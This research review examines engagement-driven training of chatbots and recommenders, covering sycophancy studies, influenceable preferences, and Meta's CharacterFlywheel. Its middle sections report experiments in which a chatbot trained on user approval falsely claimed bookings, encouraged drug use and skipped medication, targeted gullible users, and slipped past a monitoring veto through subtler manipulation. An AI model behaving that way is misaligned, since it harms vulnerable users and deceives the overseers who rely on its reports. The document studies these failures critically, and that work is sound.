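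Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. In that case, the benefit to users can rise with engagement before it falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos that one short video could have replaced. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over five messages would be similar. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available.

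A firm can survey users to check whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied, though surveys produce far less data than clicks. If sessions lengthen while the number of users falls, that is a warning sign. It is also a warning sign if many people leave as soon as they see a break reminder, because the reminder prompts them to reflect on whether they want to stay.

Return visits are more informative than minutes spent in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to make each visit. That supports Meta researchers' interest in retention. The reflective self offers less protection if visits become automatic. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, and they note that a video embedded in another app can start a session before the user decides to have one.

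### How ranking changes what creators supply

When a platform changes its ranking, creators change what they make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest in which each creator chooses an amount of quality and an amount of gaming, meaning tricks such as sensational headlines that raise engagement but make the content worse for users. In the simplest version,

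engagement = quality + gaming

user's benefit = baseline + quality − gaming/tolerance

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming.

Tricks cost creators less than quality because γ is below 1. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those whose benefit is not negative, and that post's creator earns 1.

Suppose that a user's baseline benefit and tolerance for tricks such as clickbait are both 1, and that tricks take no effort to add. A creator who invests 0.5 in quality can add 1.5 of tricks before the user's benefit reaches zero, for an engagement score of 2. A rival post with the same quality and no tricks is worth 1.5 to the user but scores only 0.5, so the platform shows the first post because of its higher score. The model therefore predicts that creators who want an audience will add tricks up to the limit, and that those who invest more in quality will add more of them.

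Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets in their feeds by how angry the author seemed. They used anger to measure gaming and likes to measure quality, and found weak correlations between the two of 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the anger itself may have led to them.

Ranking posts by engagement leaves users worse off than showing posts at random if all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive. In the example, creators have no reason to make an effort under random selection, and their plain posts are worth 1 to the user. Under engagement ranking, that value falls to 0. When users differ in tolerance, engagement ranking does better than random selection in some cases and worse in others.

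Making tricks harder can lower the quality of posts. A creator will put in at most 1 unit of effort to win a prize worth 1. When tricks take no effort, all of that can go into quality. When tricks take half as much effort as quality, a creator in the example still has to use them to keep up, and has enough effort left for at most one-third of a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, could improve what users see. But their model assumes that users judge every post perfectly before consuming it. If real users notice clickbait only after clicking, making tricks easier could lead to more of them.

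Ranking by engagement can reduce engagement. If users differ enough in their tolerance, each creator aims at a narrow group and invests little, so ranking by quality would produce more engagement overall. This can't happen when all users are alike. A firm that cares only about advertising revenue might therefore earn more by rewarding quality, if it can measure quality.

A chatbot firm produces its own answers, so it doesn't need to take part in competition among creators. It may still have to compete with other chatbot firms if people choose between chatbots on first impressions.

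### Two designs and three ways of charging

In this example with invented numbers, a firm is choosing between two designs of the same service. Users spend 10 minutes per session on Design A, which is worth $5 to them, and 15 minutes on Design B, which is worth $4.

A firm that earns 10 cents per minute of attention makes $1.00 from A and $1.50 from B, so it picks B, and its users lose a dollar's worth of benefit. It would pick A only if B drove away more than a third of the users that A would keep.

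A firm that charges users exactly what the service is worth to them earns $5 from A and $4 from B, so it picks A. If computing costs 5 cents a minute, A's advantage grows from $1.00 to $1.25 because B costs more to run. This firm's interests match its users', but only because users know what the service is worth to them and the firm can charge each of them that amount.

A subscription firm falls in between. Suppose it charges $20 a month and a user's chance of renewing starts at 50%. That chance rises by 4 percentage points for every dollar the service is worth to the user and, because use builds habit, by some number of points for every minute of use.

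| Strength of habit | Renewals with A | Renewals with B | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points per minute | 75% | 73.5% | A |
| 1 point per minute | 80% | 81% | B |

The switch comes at 0.8 points per minute, where the habit from five extra minutes exactly offsets the lost dollar of worth. With the stronger habit, the average user pays for 5 months under A and about 5.3 under B, so A brings in $100 per user and B brings in $105. But if each minute of typical session length adds 20 cents to the monthly cost of serving a user, A becomes more profitable again, earning the firm $90 per user compared with about $89.50 under B.

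A firm may therefore serve its users well or badly whether it relies on subscriptions or advertising. The outcome depends on how strongly time spent affects revenue, after costs, compared with how strongly the product's worth to users does.

### Preferences that the product can change

The example assumed that users' valuations stay fixed. Suppose instead that after six months with B, users value it at $6 and A at $4. Then even the firm that charges what its service is worth to users earns more from B. Whether B harmed its users depends on whether harm is judged by their earlier valuations or their later ones.

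Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, a system takes actions in changing circumstances to collect as much reward as possible. They add the person's current way of judging outcomes to those circumstances, so the system's actions can change both the world and how the person judges it.

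Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with zero for doing nothing, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time of the click.

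Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that result, but if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training begins, the system keeps supplying them indefinitely. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right, because the same numbers would describe a good teacher if the unwelcome material were piano practice instead of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. Limiting how far ahead a system plans only partly helps. Maximising momentary satisfaction nearly always rewards influence when the planning horizon is long enough, but a shorter horizon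 can create other incentives to influence people.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and proposes limits on how they do it. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. Under its proposal, a system should avoid setting these layers against each other, and the person should still endorse the outcome at the end. The system should also not make factual errors worse, and when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

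The remaining constraint limits the system's influence on a person's preferences. It measures this influence by comparing the preferences the person is expected to develop when using the system with those expected under a baseline, such as no intervention or a human tutor. The limit applies to both the total difference over time and the size of any single step.

Without this cap, endorsement at the end isn't enough, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a value judgement, since comparing an addicted person with how they would fare without help could protect the addiction. They also leave open the size of the cap and how to measure preferences, and they haven't tested the framework on a working system.

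Whether a change in someone's preferences served them depends on their preferences both before and after it. If they would have agreed to the change beforehand and still approve of it after some time away from the product, there is good reason to think it served them. If the two judgements conflict, someone has to decide which deserves more weight, and a firm that earns more from one answer is poorly placed to do so.

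### Whether culture can stop tracking human interests

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern from individual users to culture as a whole. Their argument has five steps:

1. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and the ones that win aren't always good for people.
2. Until now they have all depended on people to carry them. Useful practices helped their communities flourish, while very harmful ones tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed.
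3. AI systems could take over making, spreading and selecting cultural material. Earlier technologies, such as the printing press, still needed people for these roles.
4. People will adopt AI for cheap, personalised work and for patience and affection that other people can't always offer. Once many have done so, opting out becomes costly.
5. Culture then depends less on people, and harmful ideas lose an old limit on the damage they can do.

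The claim in step 2 is reasonable, but the safeguard it describes is weak. It worked through the failure of whole communities, which is slow and harmful, and Kulveit and colleagues call it imperfect. It also needs separate communities with different practices. A few chatbots used worldwide could weaken the safeguard even if people still made every cultural choice.

Step 3 combines making culture with selecting it, but the distinction matters. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, machines make all the content, yet it still moves towards what users like because users do the selecting. Culture would stop tracking human interests only if machines also took over the selecting, or if people's choices departed from their interests, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Machines already do some of the selecting when recommenders rank posts and AI judges supply training data, but firms still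 adjust these systems according to how people respond.

Kulveit and colleagues describe an early case of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on an emotionally volatile persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, can adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people still influenced what spread. Sydney first spread because readers found it fascinating, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing.

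The argument about speed is stronger, because it doesn't require machines to replace people. AI systems can produce and test many more variations than human creators, so they could find content that exploits people's weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist it. If what engages people already differs from what benefits them, optimising faster for engagement widens the gap.

In the most extreme scenario, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another. To do this, they would need to control large resources without relying on human customers. That rests on Kulveit and colleagues' separate claim that AI will replace most human labour and the income it brings. As long as most cultural production depends on people's money and attention, their choices keep some influence over it, even if those choices reflect their interests imperfectly.

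In the milder scenario, which is easier to imagine, human culture could flourish and still lose its influence, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce remarkable art while remaining marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues support all of this with reasoning and historical comparison but don't measure how far it has gone.

### When competition protects users

The main reply to these concerns is that firms lose business when their products are bad. Users can leave, business customers pay for accurate work, and a firm known for flattery or manipulation loses future sales.

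*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions on subjects ranging from investments to charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

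When given the same opening messages, 54 other models from eight companies were on average about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot. Newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy, even though firms could have made them more flattering.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied a different kind of decision, suggests the opposite. People rated themselves 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions, in both hypothetical and live chats. These ratings reflect what people said they would do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a real stake in their choice of chatbot.

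The two findings may still be compatible. Users may want a limited amount of flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level people like best. If so, competition stops firms from going far above that level. It also discourages them from going below it, even where less flattery would be better for users, because they could lose customers to firms with more agreeable models.

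Competition protects users only if they notice when a product serves them badly. A programmer quickly finds out when a chatbot's code doesn't run, but someone whose weak business plan it praised may discover the weakness a year later and never connect it with the chatbot. Business customers can often judge quality better because they can test a model on thousands of invoices and count the errors. Those charged by the amount of text also notice when padded answers raise their bills. But a firm can tune its consumer product separately, so business customers' demands don't necessarily protect consumers.

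Users also need a better alternative. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people quit only when the benefit falls to zero, so a firm without rivals can take nearly all of the benefit before anyone leaves. In the example with v = 3, a rival whose sessions were worth 3 to users would attract them long before that point if they could compare the two and switch easily. Switching is harder if a chatbot has stored months of personal history that a competitor lacks.

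For revenue to indicate whether a product serves its users, the people whose choices bring in that revenue must also bear any harm. Advertisers pay for users' attention but don't suffer when it is used badly. And if the product has changed what users value, their loyalty is weak evidence that it served them.

Even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to consider effects on other people. A chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel with a friend may please the user but hurt the friend. Customers also have little reason to protect cultural variety. In Castro and colleagues' model, each person makes a sensible choice by accepting the default draft to save effort, but everyone's work becomes more alike. A competitor can win these users with drafts that suit them better or take less time, but not by promising to keep other people's writing varied.

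## Laboratory experiments that train models to please or persuade

To test whether training on approval produces flattery, researchers train a language model on ratings, sales or votes and compare its behaviour before and after. An economic model can show that flattery would be profitable, but not that such training produces it. The experiments mostly use simulated people, since letting a chatbot learn by trial and error how to manipulate real ones would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

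### What human ratings reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran the first broad test of the idea that human ratings teach models to flatter. The five assistants they studied, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users responded to an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

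The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

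In a harder test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so they chose agreeable answers because those answers sounded right, not because they felt flattered. Those answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

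Using such a reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and gave flattering feedback. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so ratings could not have been the only source of its sycophancy.

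Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They used the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors compare chatbots), and Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries to capture diverse values.

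| The preferred answer was | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the advantage of agreeable answers came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The collections differed most when agreement was inappropriate. If a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Which raters a firm chooses and what it asks them therefore affect how much it rewards flattery.

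Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, but preference training can strengthen a weak preference. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable of two answers over the other by a ratio of 35.5 to 24.9, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. If two answers differ only in how agreeable they are and the reference model gives them equally often, training with β = 0.25 raises those odds to the fourth power, or about 4 to 1. The same training on Community Alignment would give odds of only 1.5 to 1.

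Firms also use AI judges that score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked 20 values they expected to have this effect; among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to flatter, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

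Flattery can also increase without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points. A chatbot with a memory feature may therefore flatter its users more, even if the firm never trains it on their ratings.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how closely the data from each training stage matched a pattern inside the models that is linked to sycophancy. OLMo 3, an open model, was the only one whose preference data matched the pattern more closely than the example answers from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good replies. Fixing the preference data alone may therefore leave much of the sycophancy in place.

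### Familiar text and lost variety

Raters also tend to favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters preferred answers to which a base model (one without preference training) assigned a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which describes their work, notes that even a perfect reward model keeps this "typicality bias", because it predicts what raters choose. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the bias.

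The formula for preference training shows how this bias reduces variety. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The best solution then raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. If the reference model gives two equally good openings to a story 60% and 40% of the time, and α is 0.5, training has this effect:

- With β = 0.25, the power is 3 and the more familiar opening rises to 77%.
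- With β = 0.1, the power is 6 and it rises to 92%.

The value of α here is invented. If raters had no bias towards familiar text, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

Some of this bias may not reflect real taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that forcing them to choose when they are unsure can produce ratings that reflect no preference. If annotators choose familiar text because it is quicker to judge, models will become more conventional than readers want. Adding an "unsure" option would remove some of the ratings that reflect no preference.

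Other work supports the claim that variety falls during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That figure is weak evidence about culture, because a factual question often has only one good answer. But models don't always lose variety in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that some produce more varied output than the human text they are meant to match.

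A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains verbalised sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can evidently still produce the less familiar jokes. But users have to know the technique and make the effort to use it, and in Castro and colleagues' model, such effort leads people to accept the default.

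*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes a bias towards typical-looking images in software that rates how well a picture fits a description. A developer who selected training images with such scores could make a generator's output more conventional, much as the classifier did in Ferbach and colleagues' second test. Because the paper concerns software scores, it doesn't establish that training on people's ratings narrows an image generator in the same way.

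### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. Crowdworkers usually rate conversations that someone else will have, whereas these users rate advice about their own lives, from a chatbot that may know a good deal about them. OpenAI later used this kind of approval as one reward among several for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

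They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them.
- **Booking assistance:** Users wanted a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always failed, but only the chatbot saw the error message.
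- **Action advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. Those who went ahead always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
- **Political questions:** Users revealed their ideology through their wording and asked for the chatbot's opinion.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held a large number of conversations, each lasting one or two exchanges.
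2. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that means ten of each.
4. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a form of preference training that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

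The new version then began the next round, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

The original chatbot almost never behaved badly, except sometimes in the action-advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It told a chef with a history of heroin use that a small hit before a critic's visit was "a great idea". It said it had booked a table at a restaurant whose reservation system was down. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of his anti-rejection drug, and celebrated with him when he reported feeling wonderful. It praised Stalin when asked whether political change sometimes needs violence.

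In the transplant case, as with Carroll and colleagues' Bob, the system earned approval by first changing the person.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably rate honest advice well, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of that 2% described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others appropriate advice.

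For example, the researchers twice gave the trained chatbot the same message from a restaurant owner ashamed of shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when his profile described him as willing to do so, but told him to shout more when the profile described him as easily influenced.

An example with invented ratings shows why targeting pays. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. With 2% of users susceptible, the average ratings are:

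| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 |

If a chatbot couldn't tell users apart, honesty would earn it higher ratings unless more than about 55% of users were susceptible. But a chatbot that can identify the susceptible 2% gains higher ratings by harming only them. This raises the average rating by only 0.1, so a firm that watches averages would hardly notice.

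Training on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can give this small group a large influence. If a firm ranked all its conversations together and the 2% gave honest advice the lowest ratings, their conversations would make up nearly a third of the bottom sixteenth. Much of what the model learned to avoid would then be good advice to these users.

The chatbot could target susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. Half the users in the follow-up tests were susceptible. In one test, the only clue was that the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target users faster with this clue than with descriptions of gullibility. It could also identify susceptible users from the conversation alone. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users became harmful,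 compared with 20% of the others. A firm therefore can't prevent targeting just by deleting sensitive traits from users' profiles.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the safeguard made a harmful model look safer.

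Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, because a standard test doesn't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Training on approval often left the scores unchanged, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

As a second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

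In booking assistance, the veto led the chatbot to stop claiming it had made bookings and to manipulate users more subtly, by talking them out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning the error. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never realise that this advice was hiding a fault.

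### Competing for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether competition for an audience has similar effects. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

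The model wrote two messages for each source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, many apparently taken from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each wrote some thoughts and chose a message. The simpler training method taught the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning behind it, which amounts to one round of the curation in Ferbach and colleagues' model. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

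El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per market. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The results for text feedback were:

| Market and model | Contests won against the original model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
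| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language, such as promises to "fight for the people", also became more common in campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models' social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

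The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by 29% on the same task. "Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Such errors matter in news, but "disinformation" suggests something more deliberate.

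Some of the headline comparisons also combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks.

El and Zou present the harm as a trade-off for competitive success, but the two did not always rise together. When they described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, Qwen's advantage in sales grew from 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points, while the relative increase in misrepresentation shrank from 40% to 6%. With this demographic audience, disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Populist language and misrepresentation increased on average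 with both audiences. Disinformation on social media also increased with both, by 9% with the demographic audience and 71% with the biographical one.

The harm that did occur plausibly arose because specific details make a pitch more attractive and the simulated shoppers had no way to check them. For example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The shoppers also never received the product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review, both of which are risks for real sellers.

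### Models as stand-ins for people

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models judging text favour longer answers, their own writing and text they can easily predict, and that some prefer whichever answer appears in a certain position. Training against a simulated audience may therefore teach a model to write what GPT-4o-mini in particular favours, a possibility El and Zou raise themselves.

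El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In an online survey, 38 participants compared pitches by the original and trained Llama models for 49 products, and chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. The survey shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people. Because participants judged only the pitches, it doesn't show that deception caused the gain, or that buyers would stay loyal after discovering the deception. El and Zou also treated the 925 choices as independent although each person made about 24 of them, which overstates the statistical certainty. They did not run a similar test for votes or likes.

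Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky choices to always turn out well. They point to a lower-stakes experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince people of wrong answers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful. It is not known how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, or how often they would do so.

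The training also gave approval more influence than a firm probably would. Williams and colleagues trained on approval alone in most runs and continued until it stopped rising, while Meta's experiments combined predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A safety reward could outweigh the user's approval if it scores the same reply, whereas separate safety examples may not. But the veto also applied to the same replies and missed the subtler manipulation, so extra rewards help only with harms that the judge can recognise.

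Despite these limits, the targeting experiment is good evidence that users' rewards caused the change in the model's behavior. After one course of training, the same model treated two groups of users differently, in ways that matched what each group rewarded. General damage from further training would have affected both groups. El and Zou's evidence is weaker on this point because they compared the trained models only with the originals, and not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages. Some of the extra errors could therefore have come from the additional training itself rather than from the audience's choices.

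The size of the effect in a commercial chatbot depends on how many users reward harmful replies, how well the model can identify those users and how much weight the firm gives their approval. A firm could begin to measure the effect by having people read the conversations its users rated most highly, where successful manipulation would be concentrated. Williams and colleagues note that only the developer can check a model on its own training conversations, so outsiders would have to rely on the firm to do this.

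## Engagement training tested on live users

A firm with a live product can observe what its actual users reward, whereas researchers can program simulated users to reward flattery. Meta, the companion-chatbot firm Chai Research and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor have each described training or selecting models for engagement and then testing them on the public. The most detailed account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create, share and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

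### One cycle at Meta

Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the following spring. A typical cycle after the launch had five steps:

1. **Collect traffic.** Engineers filter logged conversations for privacy and safety and remove near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges.
2. **Rank replies.** Trained annotators read a conversation, or chat with the character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
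3. **Train reward models.** Bradley–Terry models learn to predict the annotators' rankings. Separate models predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone will write again within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.
4. **Train the chat model.** An existing model writes several replies to each of many user prompts, and the engineers keep the highest-scoring reply if it passes a threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general model, trains on these replies along with other data. A small round of direct preference optimisation fixes urgent faults, and reinforcement learning then raises the scores further.
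5. **Test the result.** For seven days, typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and another 10% stays on the current one.

CharacterFlywheel documents how Meta trains commercial models partly on selected outputs. A reward model picks the best of several replies, and Meta trains on it. Ferbach and colleagues modelled the same kind of curation, but with users making the choice. Training starts from Llama 3.1 instead of the previous character model, and the mix includes Llama's general training data. Both should slow the loss of variety, but Meta doesn't disclose what share of the mix consists of selected replies.

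The firm also has a reason to keep retraining on recent conversations. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with the newest version instead of older ones, users who chatted at all chatted 10.6% more.

### Seven days at a time

Meta reports two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at all during the week.

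Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who stop. If 50 active users send 1,000 messages, they average 20 each. If a new version then drives away ten light users who sent four messages each, the remaining 40 still send 960, an average of 24. Depth has risen by 20% although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, so the two measures need to be read together.

The table shows the results for the eight public versions. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's, first on prompts from users and then on prompts from internal testers.

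| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

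According to the paper's introduction, seven of the eight versions beat the baseline on both measures, but its appendix, from which these figures come, shows six. Seven versions had a positive figure for breadth and seven for depth, though not the same seven. Only four had clear gains on both.

If every gain lasted and compounded, the eight tests together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Those figures are probably too high. Nie and colleagues report no direct test of V15 against V7, and they acknowledge that model updates don't account for all of the product's growth.

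Some of the gains also came from new features. V9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test, about as much as the whole V9 release did. In V10 the characters began to send pictures unprompted. I put more weight on V11, V13 and V14 because their gains in depth were large and the paper mentions no comparable new feature, though it doesn't isolate what caused those gains.

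### The version that failed

Users who chatted with V12 engaged less than those who kept the old version, even though V12 had the highest reward-model win rate in the series, at 70.7% of user prompts.

Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting, meaning that the chat model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors on one kind of conversation. Their evidence is the gap between the two kinds of prompt. On internal prompts, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's only 43.7% of the time.

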